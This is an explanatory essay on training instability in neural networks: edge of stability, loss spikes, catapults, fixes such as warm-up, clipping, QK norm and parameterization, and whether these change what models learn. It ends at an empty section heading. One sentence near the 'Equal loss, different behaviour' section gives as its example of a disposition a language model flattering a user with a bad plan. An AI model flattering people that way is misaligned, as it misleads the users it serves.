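# Whether Training Instabilities and Their Fixes Shape What AI Models Learn

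## What training instability is, how it is fixed, and why it might matter for behaviour

Training fits a neural network to data through a series of updates meant to lower the network's error. Training is unstable when the updates raise the error instead, either temporarily or permanently. This is a routine problem in building large models, so engineers watch for it and have standard remedies, from smaller updates to changes in the network's architecture. They judge a remedy mainly by whether the error starts falling again. A separate question is whether the instability or the remedy also changes what the network learns, meaning which patterns in the data it comes to rely on and how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

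### Loss, gradients and curvature

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training data. For a language model, the loss is large when the model gives a low probability to the word that comes next. Gradient descent lowers the loss in steps. Each step computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate, written η, controls how far the weights move.

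The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into updates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient at each step from a batch, a small random sample of the training examples, because using the whole dataset would take too long. Adam, the usual choice for language models, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient (m) and squared gradient (v). It moves the weight by η·m/√v, where η is the learning rate, so each weight has its own effective step size.

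The gradient is the slope of the loss, and the curvature is how fast that slope changes. With many weights, the curvatures form a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian. Its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most.

An example with a single weight x shows why curvature limits the learning rate. Let the loss be ½λx², a parabola with its minimum at x = 0 and curvature λ everywhere. The slope at x is λx, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces x with x − ηλx, which multiplies it by 1 − ηλ. Suppose η = 0.1. If λ = 15, the factor is −0.5, so each step carries x across the minimum but halves its distance from it, and after ten steps about a thousandth of the original distance remains. If λ = 21, the factor is −1.1, so each step carries x across the minimum to a point 10% farther away, and after ten steps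 the distance is about 2.6 times what it was at the start. The stability threshold is the curvature at which the factor equals −1, which is λ = 2/η, or 20 in this example.

With many weights, the same arithmetic applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, as *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) explains. If the curvature is too high along just one of these directions, the whole run becomes unstable, even while the weights converge along all the others. Other optimizers also have a threshold, but it differs from the one for plain gradient descent. Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous update to the new one, raises it to (2 + 2β)/η in its standard form. For Adam, the threshold applies to the curvature after Adam's weight-by-weight rescaling. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature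 for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) gives a threshold that works out to 38/η at the common momentum setting of 0.9, ignoring weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero).

### The edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on the full dataset, without the noise of batches, and measured the sharpness during training. While the sharpness was below 2/η, it tended to rise, which they named progressive sharpening. The parabola suggests that a small enough learning rate would keep the sharpness under this threshold, but they found that this does not happen at practical learning rates.

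In one run, a small network learned to classify 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, at a learning rate of 0.01. Once the sharpness reached the threshold of 200, the weights swung back and forth along the steepest direction, further each time, just as on the parabola, and after some 215 steps the loss jumped. On a parabola, the swings would have kept growing without limit. Here, the loss started falling again, unevenly from step to step but steadily over longer stretches, while the sharpness hovered at or slightly above 200. This regime is called the edge of stability. In another run, cutting the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 raised the threshold from 200 to 300, and the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near the new threshold.

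Training can stay clear of the edge of stability, but it then takes many more steps. For one standard image network on CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues calculated that a learning rate low enough to be safe throughout would need at least 16,622 steps. At a rate of 0.16, which put training at the edge, the network finished in 329 steps. Mild instability is therefore normal for this kind of training at any reasonable speed.

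The value 2/η applies to full-batch gradient descent. Under SGD, the sharpness need not settle at any fixed number, although larger learning rates and smaller batches lower it. Measuring sharpness directly takes too much computation for large language models, so Kalra and colleagues instead measured the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss, which takes five or six evaluations of the model to find. Using this measure, they observed edge-of-stability behaviour in their own GPT-style models. They also examined saved copies of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with seven billion weights, and found that after an early drop its curvature rose through the rest of pretraining. The model's learning rate was falling during that time, so its stability threshold was rising too. The measurement therefore shows progressive sharpening at that size, but it does not show that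 the model was at the edge of stability.

Cohen and colleagues said they did not know whether sharp solutions differ in any important way from less sharp ones.

### Spikes, divergence and their causes

A loss spike is a sudden rise in training loss from which the run recovers. If the run does not recover, it has diverged. The K2 Team, an open language model developer in Abu Dhabi, flags a spike when the loss is more than five times its typical fluctuation above its recent median. The team introduced this measure in *K2-V2* (2025) and used it again in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of six models. In the first phase of training the largest model, which has 375 billion weights, half of the spikes lasted four steps or fewer, but one raised the loss from about 0.9 to 5.4 and kept it above 2 for 151 steps.

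Some spikes are catapults, which happen when the learning rate is too large for the local curvature. The weights swing outwards and the loss shoots up, but the weights then reach a flatter region where the same learning rate is tolerable, and the loss comes down. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2024) describes a second, higher learning rate beyond which the weights don't reach a flatter region in time. Under SGD the loss may then go to infinity, while under Adam training may stall near its starting loss.

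Divergence can also come late in training, with little warning. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, trained two language models of 404 million weights whose losses were nearly identical for most of the run, until the one with the higher learning rate began to get worse and never recovered. The cause was a loss of numerical precision. A language model turns a list of scores, called logits, into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change those probabilities. Under Adam the average score can drift, which would be harmless in exact arithmetic. But the low-precision number formats that make training cheaper represent large numbers coarsely, so small differences between scores are lost when the scores are large. In a smaller test model, computing the final layer in 32-bit precision kept the run stable, while 16-bit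 precision did not.

Adam can also produce spikes in another way. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025), a small Transformer (the architecture behind most language models) had seven spikes, and Adam's running average of squared gradients was shrinking before each one. Adam divides by the square root of that average, so its effective steps grow as the average shrinks. The spikes occurred when the curvature along the gradient stayed above the threshold.

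"Instability" covers several mechanisms. A catapult inherently ends in a flatter region of the loss landscape, but rounding error doesn't imply any comparable outcome. There is no reason to assume that a finding about one kind of unstable run applies to another.

### The usual fixes

- A lower learning rate raises the stability threshold, so that steeper regions become tolerable. It costs speed and sometimes quality: the developers of a family of chemistry models reported in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) that a much lower rate prevented their spikes but left the final loss higher.
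- Warm-up starts training at a tiny learning rate and raises it over the first few hundred or thousand steps. Kalra and Barkeshli found that its main benefit is to bring the network into flatter regions, where it can stand a larger rate afterwards.
- Gradient clipping shortens the gradient whenever its overall length exceeds a set limit. On the largest K2-Horizon model it came into play on 1.5% of steps in the first phase of pretraining and 0.5% in the second.
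- Restarting returns the run to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from before the spike, and some teams also skip the data that came just before the trouble. For the fast spikes they studied, Chen and colleagues found that skipping the triggering batches merely postponed the next spike, which points to the state of the weights or the optimizer as part of the cause.
- Normalization rescales the network's internal activations to a standard size during the computation. RMSNorm, the variant in many current language models, divides each vector of activations by the root of its mean square.
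- QK norm applies normalization to the queries and keys, the vectors that a Transformer compares in its attention layers to decide which earlier words bear on the current one. Without it the comparison scores can grow until nearly all the attention falls on a single word and training breaks down. With it, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, could train a model of 1.2 billion weights at a learning rate of 0.3, far above normal.
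- Parameterization is the rule that sets how initial weights, outputs and learning rates scale with the size of the network. A well-chosen rule lets engineers tune the learning rate on a small model and carry it over to a large one, though in the experiments of Wortsman and colleagues it did not remove the need for QK norm at high rates.

These fixes differ greatly in how much they can affect what a model learns. Clipping changes only the training steps where the gradient is too large. Normalization changes the function that the network computes on every input, even in runs that would have been stable without it. Parameterization can have a still larger effect. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the field, explains that in very wide networks one family of scaling rules leads to lazy training, in which the internal features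 barely move from their random starting state, and another leads to rich training, in which they change substantially and adapt to the data. An engineer who picks a scaling rule for stability may therefore also be deciding whether the network learns new features.

Warm-up works partly through instability. Where the sharpness falls by itself early in training, a slow warm-up just allows time for that to happen. Where the sharpness tends to rise, Kalra and Barkeshli observed that the increasing learning rate repeatedly reaches the stability threshold and triggers small catapults, each of which lowers the sharpness. A run with warm-up may have a smooth loss curve even if it spent its first thousand steps at that threshold.

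### Equal loss, different behaviour

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents and uses to produce its output. Generalization is how well the network performs on inputs that were not in its training data. A disposition is how a model tends to behave on inputs where its training did not determine the answer. An example is whether a language model tends to flatter a user with a bad plan in a situation unlike any in its training.

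A toy example shows that the loss alone does not determine a model's dispositions. Suppose every training image shows either a red circle, labelled +1, or a blue square, labelled −1. Write s for shape (+1 for a circle, −1 for a square) and c for colour (+1 for red, −1 for blue). A model that outputs a·s + b·c fits all the training images perfectly whenever a + b = 1. It goes by shape alone if a = 1 and b = 0, and by colour alone if a = 0 and b = 1. Both versions have zero loss, but for a blue circle the first outputs +1 and the second −1. If the labels were meant to mark shape, colour is a spurious correlation, a link that holds in the training data but not in use, and further training on the same images would not expose it. Researchers call this underspecification, as in D'Amour, Heller and colleagues' *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020).

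In this version, the starting weights, not the loss, determine which of the two models training produces. Shape and colour always agree in training, so a and b receive identical updates and the difference between them never changes. Stability doesn't affect the result because the sharpness is the same at every solution.

A small change to the model makes stability affect which solutions training can reach. Suppose a = u² and b = 4v², gradient descent adjusts u and v, and the loss is half the squared error. The perfect solutions still satisfy a + b = 1, but their sharpness now differs. At zero loss, sharpness is the sum of the squares of the output's slopes with respect to u and v. These slopes are 2u and 8v, so the sharpness is 4a + 16b, which is 4 for the pure shape model and 16 for the pure colour model. At a learning rate of 0.1, the stability threshold is 20, so training can settle at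 either. At 0.2, the threshold is 10, so training can settle only where b is at most one half. In those models, colour does not outweigh shape when the two features conflict.

Doubling the learning rate ruled out a disposition only because v² has a factor of 4 in front of it. If the 4 were in front of u² instead, the same learning rate would rule out the shape models. So even if instability selects features in real networks, this argument gives no reason to expect it to select the ones a designer would want.

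### Two expectations

Some researchers expect real networks to behave like the toy model, with the training procedure affecting which solution they reach. Simon and colleagues collect a good deal of evidence for this view. They report that the learning rate and batch size affect how well a network generalizes and how far it can be compressed, and that apparently minor changes to the set-up can lead to a different class of solution. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that designers should choose optimizers for the kind of solution they produce.

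The effects of earlier training can also persist inside a network. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks on handwritten digits from identical starting weights. One network in each pair learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the reverse order. Both then received the same data in the same order. In 16 of 20 pairs, the networks' accuracies ended up within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but the two networks classified about 3% of test images differently and their internal representations remained measurably different. In a longer run of five pairs, 50,000 steps of common training did not close the gap. However, reversing the order of tasks is a much bigger difference than a loss spike, and these were very small networks on an easy problem.

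The other school expects data and objective to matter most, so training runs should reach much the same model by different routes. This view has strong evidence too. Simon and colleagues review findings that networks with different starting weights, widths and architectures develop similar internal representations, and that the similarity grows as models get larger and better. Two image generators of quite different design can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. On this view, independent runs learn the same structure but express it in different coordinates, as *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) puts it. However, the amount of convergence found depends on how similarity is measured, and Simon and colleagues list its extent as an open problem.

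An experiment in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (Lee and Lee, 2026) partly supports both sides. Lee and Lee trained small image networks with ten optimizers over a wide range of learning rates. At low rates, after a simple rescaling, the loss and sharpness curves from all ten nearly coincided, as if only the data and the network mattered. At high rates the curves separated at the edge of stability, which makes that the place to look for an influence of the training procedure. But loss and sharpness are coarse measures, and Lee and Lee did not test which features the networks used.

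The two expectations conflict less than they seem to. Most evidence for convergence comes from inputs like those the networks trained on, and on such inputs the shape model and the colour model also agree perfectly. Two large models could share nearly all of their internal structure and still differ in the few cases where the training data did not determine the answer, which are the cases that matter for dispositions.

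### Three questions to keep apart

To show that instability itself influences what a network learns, an experiment has to change whether a run is unstable while holding everything else fixed. This is difficult because raising the learning rate, which brings instability, also amplifies the noise from random batches and moves the weights further at each step. Either of these effects could alter the result even if instability had no influence.

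The fixes could affect what a network learns, even in runs that were never close to becoming unstable. Chen and colleagues compared five pairs of runs. The runs in each pair shared a seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as initial weights and data order) and differed only in whether the normalization layers had adjustable gains. The gains greatly reduced the fast spikes, but they also gave the network more trainable weights, so any difference in behaviour between the paired models could come from either change.

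An unstable episode leaves a trace if it causes a lasting difference in weights, representations or behaviour from which someone could later infer that it happened. Two runs with different seeds also end in different networks, so a trace has to be distinguishable from that ordinary variation. The episode also has to be part of the history of the final weights, which isn't always the case. Of the 267 spike episodes that the K2 Team counted in the first phase of training its largest model, 184 occurred on branches that the engineers later abandoned when they restarted from an earlier checkpoint. The released model's weights never passed through those episodes, which could have affected them only through whatever the restarts changed.

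## What theory predicts about the solutions unstable training reaches

In the shape-and-colour model, doubling the learning rate ruled out the steepest solutions. That argument covers only where training can settle, not how a run that has already become unstable reaches a flatter region instead of diverging, or whether the flatter weights compute a different function. Theorists have explained in some detail how small networks reach flatter regions. Whether the function changes depends on the network and the data.

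### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

The loss near the edge of stability resembles a valley. The sharpest direction runs across it, and the weights bounce between the walls while moving slowly along the floor. Let w be a point on the floor, λ₁ the sharpness there, and x the distance of the weights from the floor. The loss is then roughly L(w) + ½λ₁x². Gradient descent can lower this sum by moving along the valley to where λ₁ is smaller. On a parabola λ₁ is the same everywhere, so gradient descent can't reduce it and the swings grow without limit. In a neural network λ₁ varies, and the pull towards lower sharpness grows with x².

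Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, worked out the consequences by expanding the loss to third order, the lowest order at which changes in curvature appear. Their account needs two quantities:

α = −⟨∇L, ∇λ₁⟩ and β = ‖∇λ₁‖²

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, ∇λ₁ is the direction in which the sharpness rises fastest, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product. So α measures how fast ordinary gradient descent raises the sharpness, and β measures how fast the sharpness falls when the weights move straight against ∇λ₁. If y is the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η, one step changes x and y approximately like this:

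x′ = −(1 + ηy)x

y′ = y + η(α − ½βx²)

These equations produce a cycle:

1. While x is small, the sharpness rises by about ηα per step.
2. Once y is positive, x changes sign at every step and grows exponentially, and the loss goes up.
3. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the pull towards lower sharpness outweighs the progressive sharpening, and y starts to fall.
4. When the sharpness drops below 2/η, the swings die down and the sharpness starts to rise again.

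Over a whole cycle the sharpness ends up roughly where it began, so ½x² must average α/β. The lasting effect of the oscillation is therefore an extra drift, which adds to the ordinary downhill direction −∇L:

−(α/β)∇λ₁

The drift cancels the part of the downhill movement that would have raised the sharpness and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose there are two weights, with −∇L = (3, 4) and ∇λ₁ = (0, 2). Then α = 8 and β = 4, so the drift is (0, −4) and the total movement is (3, 0). The first weight moves as before, while the second stops. The loss still falls, but at a rate of 9 instead of 25 per unit of learning rate.

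Damian and colleagues conclude that gradient descent at the edge of stability approximately minimizes the loss under the constraint that sharpness stays at or below 2/η. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same drift to predict which groups of training examples benefit from it. The next section describes their experiments.

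Damian and colleagues tested their equations on two small image networks and a two-layer Transformer that classified the sentiment of sentences. Throughout training, the actual weights stayed close to the constrained path and moved steadily away from gradient flow, the idealized path that infinitely small steps would follow. In these networks, instability therefore changed both the route the weights took and where they ended up.

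Their theorem assumes that only one direction is unstable and that ordinary descent keeps raising the sharpness. They didn't explain why descent raises the sharpness, and it doesn't always do so. In Lee and Lee's learning-rate sweeps, the sharpness fell below its initial value at low learning rates, and progressive sharpening occurred only above a certain rate.

### Averaging out the oscillation

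In practice, several directions often become unstable at once, and their oscillations interact and make the exact path chaotic. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes only the average path. Its "central flow" is a smooth curve that moves downhill on the loss plus a penalty on curvature. The penalty depends on how widely the weights swing in each unstable direction, and the theory determines these widths by requiring that no curvature rise above the threshold. With a single unstable direction, the penalty adds exactly the drift −(α/β)∇λ₁ to the downhill direction.

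The curve tracked the averaged weights of several kinds of small network over thousands of steps and predicted the size of the oscillations. Two runs whose oscillations differ in timing but not in average size should therefore follow nearly the same long-term path, which is a reason to doubt that one small catapult among many at the edge of stability would have a lasting effect of its own. The prediction doesn't extend to large loss spikes, which made the approximation inaccurate in some experiments.

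The central flow also separates two effects of the learning rate. A larger rate moves the weights faster along a given path, and it shrinks the set of weight values that the path can enter. Only the second effect changes where the path ends. Comparing a short run at a high rate with an equally short run at a low rate mixes the two effects.

Cohen and colleagues analysed RMSProp, an adaptive optimizer equivalent to Adam without momentum, starting with a simplified version that uses one step size for all weights. At the edge of stability, its actual step size settles at 2/λ₁, the largest stable value at the current weights, whatever learning rate the engineer chooses. The chosen rate controls only how strongly the oscillation reduces sharpness. A higher rate often slows progress at first but leads the weights to flatter regions, where the optimizer can take larger steps. When the researchers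 removed this effect from their equations, the loss fell more slowly in the long run. Full RMSProp, which sets a separate step size for each weight, shows the same pattern.

### The catapult, step by step

Sharpness rises gradually to the threshold at the edge of stability, but a catapult can begin with sharpness far above it. In *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) studied a network simple enough to solve exactly. It has one input, n linear hidden neurons, and one output. If u holds the weights into the hidden neurons and v the weights out of them, the output for an input of 1 is f = u·v/√n. The only training example has input 1 and label 0, so the loss is ½f².

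The second quantity to follow is the tangent kernel λ, which measures how strongly the output responds to a gradient step. It is the sum of the squared slopes of the output with respect to all the weights, which here equals (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n. When the loss reaches zero, λ is also the sharpness. One step of gradient descent gives exactly:

f′ = f(1 − ηλ + η²f²/n)

λ′ = λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

When η = 1, n = 100, λ = 3 and f = 1, the stability threshold is 2, so the run starts well above it.

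| Step | Output f | Kernel λ | Loss ½f² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1.99 | 2.99 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 2.95 | 7.53 |
| 3 | −6.98 | 2.79 | 24.39 |
| 4 | 9.11 | 2.20 | 41.47 |
| 5 | −3.40 | 0.71 | 5.77 |
| 6 | −1.37 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 7 | −0.94 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| 10 | −0.43 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

For the first few steps, f roughly doubles and changes sign each time, while λ hardly changes because f²/n is tiny. By step 4, f² is almost as large as n. The update then reduces λ by 1.49 in a single step, which brings it below the threshold. After that, f shrinks toward zero and λ settles at about 0.18. The loss rises more than eightyfold before it falls to zero.

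The outcome depends on the learning rate relative to the initial λ. Below 2/λ, or 0.67 here, there is no catapult. At η = 0.5, f roughly halves at each step and λ ends at 2.98. Above 4/λ, or 1.33, the second bracket in the equation for λ is positive, so λ grows along with f and the run diverges. In networks with the ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative values with zero, Lewkowycz and colleagues found an upper limit on the learning rate closer to 12/λ.

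After the catapult the weights are much flatter, but the network has learned the same function as in the stable run, which outputs zero for every input. Flatness is a property of the weights, and many different sets of weights can compute the same function. *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) studies an even smaller model, whose output is the product of two weights, x and y. Doubling x and halving y changes the sharpness but not the output, and the sharpness can be arbitrarily large for the same function. A push towards flatter weights can therefore leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

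A catapult can change a network's dispositions when the training data leave something open. Suppose the catapult network has a second input, z, which is always 0 in training. The weights from z into the hidden neurons never receive a gradient, so they keep their random starting values. But the response to z also depends on the output weights v, which training changes. In the stable run at η = 0.5, v stays almost the same, and so does the network's arbitrary response to z. In the catapult run, v shrinks to about a quarter of its starting length, and the response to z shrinks with it. Both networks fit the training example perfectly, but they give different answers when z is not 0.

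In this case the catapult weakened the network's random response to z rather than selecting between two meaningful features. It also left λ low, so further training on the same input would start about 17 times more slowly than after the stable run. But smaller initial weights would have produced a low λ and a weak response to z without any instability, so no one could infer from the final network alone that a catapult had happened.

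### When the step size decides what a network learns

Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022), in *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, found a task on which training with small steps fails to learn a useful feature. Each input is a list of d numbers, all with Gaussian noise, and one also carries a signal, which is +3 or −3 in their main experiment. The network has to report the sign of the signal without knowing its position. Its ReLU neurons add a shared bias b to each number before applying the ReLU. Half of the noise gets through when b = 0, but a sufficiently negative b removes most of it while the signal survives. Ahn and colleagues call a neuron with such a bias a threshold neuron.

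Ahn and colleagues trained networks with d = 200 at different learning rates, starting with the bias b at 0. They kept the number of steps times the learning rate the same for every run, so runs with higher learning rates didn't get more training overall. At rates of 0.000025 and 0.00025, b barely moved. At 0.0025 it fell noticeably, while the loss went up and down and the output weights oscillated wildly. Test accuracy rose with the learning rate. The researchers also proved that in a simplified model of early training, the outcome changes abruptly at a learning rate of 8π/d², about 0.00063 here. Below that rate the bias ends close to zero, and above it the network learns threshold neurons.

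The critical learning rate follows from the stability threshold. In the simplified model, the curvature along the oscillating direction is proportional to g(b)², where g(b) is a neuron's average output on pure noise. Training is stable only if g(b)² is at most 4/(ηd²). At b = 0, g(b)² equals 1/(2π), which meets this condition exactly when the learning rate η is at most 8π/d². At higher learning rates, b must fall, reducing the network's response to noise, before training can settle. At η = 0.0025, for instance, b must fall to about −0.5.

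This is the clearest theoretical case of instability producing a feature. As in the shape-and-colour model, the result depends on the flatter solution also happening to be the useful one. Here, ignoring the noise makes the loss flatter and is also right for the task. If the faint numbers had carried the information, the same pressure toward flatness would have worked against learning them.

Large steps can also favour simple solutions without crossing the stability threshold. A diagonal linear network multiplies each input i by a product of two weights, uᵢvᵢ, and adds up the results. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) studies the case where many such predictors fit the data but only one is sparse, meaning that it uses very few inputs. Under SGD with large steps, the loss levels off above zero. Meanwhile, the products for the irrelevant inputs shrink exponentially, and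 lowering the learning rate afterwards recovers the sparse predictor.

The weights shrink because random gradient swings multiply them by factors whose product is less than 1. One step of SGD with gradient g multiplies uᵢ + vᵢ by 1 − ηg and uᵢ − vᵢ by 1 + ηg. If ηg alternates between 0.3 and −0.3, each pair of steps multiplies both quantities by 0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91, so they shrink even though the gradients cancel out. For the relevant inputs, a steady gradient from the data prevents this collapse. The weights shrank in the same way in the catapult, but here the swings come from the random choice of batches. As Gan points out, analyses of large steps in diagonal networks do not link the effect to the threshold 2/η. They support the claim that the learning rate affects which features a network uses, but they aren't evidence that instability is the reason.

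### Stable solutions that generalize badly

Many researchers hope that flat solutions generalize better than sharp ones. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, tested this idea mathematically for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They proved that stability puts a limit on the network's total weight, in which each neuron counts according to how much of the data activates it:

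Σ |aₖ|·gₖ ≤ 1/η − ½ + (R + 1)√(2L)

Here aₖ is the combined size of neuron k's input and output weights, R is the largest length of an input, L is the training loss, and gₖ is how much each unit of aₖ counts towards the limit on the right-hand side. When the loss is zero, that limit is 9.5 for a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.6 for a rate of 0.9. A larger learning rate therefore forces the network towards smoother functions, and in the extreme towards a straight line or flat plane.

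How much a neuron counts toward the limit depends partly on the square of the fraction of examples on which it is active. Because of this term alone, a neuron that responds to 1% of the data counts 1/2,500 as much as one that responds to half of it. A network can therefore stay within the limit with neurons that have very large weights but respond to only a few examples each. Such neurons are good at memorizing individual labels, including wrong ones. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering, because the neurons break the dataset into small pieces.

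The loophole widens as inputs have more components. In a high-dimensional ball, nearly all points lie close to the surface, and there are exponentially many directions from which a neuron can cut off a small cap containing a few of them. The generalization gap, the difference between a network's error on new data and on its training data, shrinks as the dataset grows, but for the worst stable solutions it shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), where n is now the number of examples and d the number of input components. At this rate, halving the gap takes 1,024 times as much data when d is 19. For networks trained with weight decay, the known rate is about n^(−1/4), so halving the gap takes 16 times as much data in any dimension.

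Gradient descent at the edge of stability can end in a flat solution that still memorizes the training data. Liang and colleagues trained a network of 2,048 neurons on 512 noisy examples of a simple linear function with ten inputs. At a learning rate of 0.9, the sharpness oscillated around the stability threshold, and each neuron responded to at most about 10% of the data. The network fitted the noise, and its mean squared error was 1.105, about the variance of the noise. With weight decay and a learning rate of 0.01, all neurons stayed active and the error was 0.055. The two runs differed in both learning rate and weight decay, so the comparison doesn't show that the large steps caused the memorization.

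How easily this happens depends on the shape of the data. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) showed in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* that if the inputs lie on a few low-dimensional planes, the guarantee depends on the dimension of the planes rather than the number of input components. If the inputs instead lie on the surface of a sphere, a plane can separate any one of them from the rest. A network with one neuron per example can then fit any labels, even random ones, with a sharpness of little more than 1. Such a solution is stable at nearly every learning rate below 2, so stability rules out almost nothing for this kind of data.

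An experiment with inputs of 50 components confirmed the contrast, using the same starting weights and training recipe for both datasets. When the inputs lay on a sphere, the network fitted the noise and ended with an error of 1.02, and most neurons responded to less than 10% of the data. When the inputs lay on a set of 20 lines, the error was 0.07, and many neurons responded to between 10% and 40%. Because only the data differed, this experiment is stronger evidence for the role of geometry than the earlier one is for the role of step size. The same pattern appeared with real images. A network resisted memorizing noisy labels for tens of thousands of steps when the inputs were handwritten digits, but quickly memorized them when the inputs were Gaussian noise.

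Liang and colleagues also ask whether batch normalization, which rescales activations using statistics from each batch, makes memorization easier by spreading representations more evenly in all directions. The question applies more directly to RMSNorm, which puts every activation vector on a sphere before applying any adjustable gains. The theorem covers inputs to a network with one hidden layer, so it doesn't establish what happens inside a deep one. Activations on a sphere can also keep low-dimensional structure that makes them hard to shatter. Still, a fix such as RMSNorm could affect memorization in this way even in runs that were never unstable.

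Newer work analyses whole sets of solutions rather than individual ones. With a constant learning rate and random batches, the weights may never settle but keep wandering over a bounded set. Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, proved a bound on the largest generalization gap anywhere in that set. The bound depends on what they call the sharpness dimension, which they modelled on an older measure, the Lyapunov dimension. In a two-dimensional space, if each step stretches distances by 10% in one direction and halves them in the other, the resulting set has a Lyapunov dimension of about 1.14. Contraction in most directions can offset expansion in a few, so an unstable run may explore a set whose dimension is much lower than the number of weights.

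Their bound uses all the eigenvalues of the Hessian, whereas most earlier work used only the largest one or their sum. This is consistent with the shattering finding that two networks with the same sharpness can generalize very differently. Tuci and colleagues report that experiments on simple networks and on GPT-2, an early language model, support the theory. But a small gap means only that performance on new data from the same source will resemble performance on the training data. The shape model and the colour model both have a gap of zero as long as shape and colour agree, so the bound does not predict which of the two a run will produce.

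### Lazy and rich training

All of these results assume a particular rule for scaling the network, and that rule can matter more than whether the run is stable. In the catapult network, one step of gradient descent changes the weight into hidden neuron i by −ηe·vᵢ/√n, where e is the error (the output minus the label). If η, e and vᵢ are all 1, the weight falls by 0.1 when n is 100 and by 0.01 when n is 10,000. The output still changes by a normal amount because it adds up small contributions from all n neurons. A very wide network can therefore fit the data while every hidden feature stays almost the same.

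This is the lazy regime, in which the network behaves like a linear model whose features were fixed by the random initial weights. Researchers also call it the kernel regime because the tangent kernel stays constant.

Maximal-update parameterization, which Yang and Hu introduced in 2021, keeps training in the rich regime at any width n, so features adapt to the data. For a network with one hidden layer, this amounts to dividing the output by n instead of √n and multiplying the learning rate by n. The change in each hidden weight is then −ηe·vᵢ, which doesn't depend on n, and the change in the output also stays about the same size as n grows. Deeper networks need separate rules for different layers, but the aim is still for every layer's features to move as far as they can without making the output blow up as the width grows.

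CompleteP, which Dey and colleagues proposed in 2025, does something similar for depth. A Transformer consists of L blocks, each of which adds its output to a running total. Engineers have to scale down these outputs to stop the total from growing too large. With a scaling factor of 1/√L, each block's output may change by only about 1/√L per step if the total is to change by a normal amount. That limit is 0.1 for 100 blocks and shrinks as the network gets deeper, so each block becomes lazy even though the network as a whole is learning. CompleteP uses a factor of 1/L, which lets each block's output change by a normal amount at any depth.

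Neither rule guarantees better features, though. If colour is the easier pattern to learn in the training images, a rich network can become very good at detecting colour. The initial scale of the weights also affects which regime a network is in, and the section on sweeps covers experiments that vary this scale.

Instability can push a network out of the lazy regime. At the peak of the catapult, f was 9.1 and √n was 10, so a single step changed each hidden weight by 0.91·vᵢ, about nine times as much as the first step. The fixed-kernel description therefore holds only for learning rates up to 2/λ. The transition becomes more abrupt as the network gets wider, and *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) compares it to a phase transition in physics. Ahn and colleagues noticed that the switch from small to large steps in their richer experiments resembled the switch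 from lazy to rich training. If the resemblance is more than superficial, instability should matter most in networks whose parameterization would otherwise keep them lazy, and less under parameterizations such as maximal-update, where features change even without instability. None of these papers tests that prediction.

### How far this applies to language models

Most of the theory concerns gradient descent on the full dataset. When training uses random batches, the noise also pushes it towards flatter regions. According to Damian and colleagues, this push acts on something close to the sum of the curvatures, while instability acts on the largest one. Both effects may be present in a real run, and the flatness of the final model isn't enough to tell which one caused it.

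The theory also often assumes squared loss, whereas language models use cross-entropy, which penalizes low probabilities for the right answer. Damian and colleagues had to extend their equations for some experiments with logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. The central flow also tends to be less accurate under cross-entropy. Gan proved that training at the edge of stability can converge for a class of losses that includes two-class cross-entropy, but only for a model with two weights. None of this work covers divergence caused by rounding errors.

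It is uncertain whether large language models train at the edge of stability. Kalra and colleagues saw their own GPT-style models do so, but their measurements of OLMo-2 7B left the question open because its learning rate was falling while its curvature rose. If a run stays at the edge, its curvature should rise in inverse proportion to the learning rate. If the curvature rises more slowly than that, the run is moving away from the edge. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to multiply the learning rate by the curvature, measured after Adam's rescaling, at many points in the run and check whether the product stays near the threshold of about 38.

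## Experiments that start or stop instability within a run

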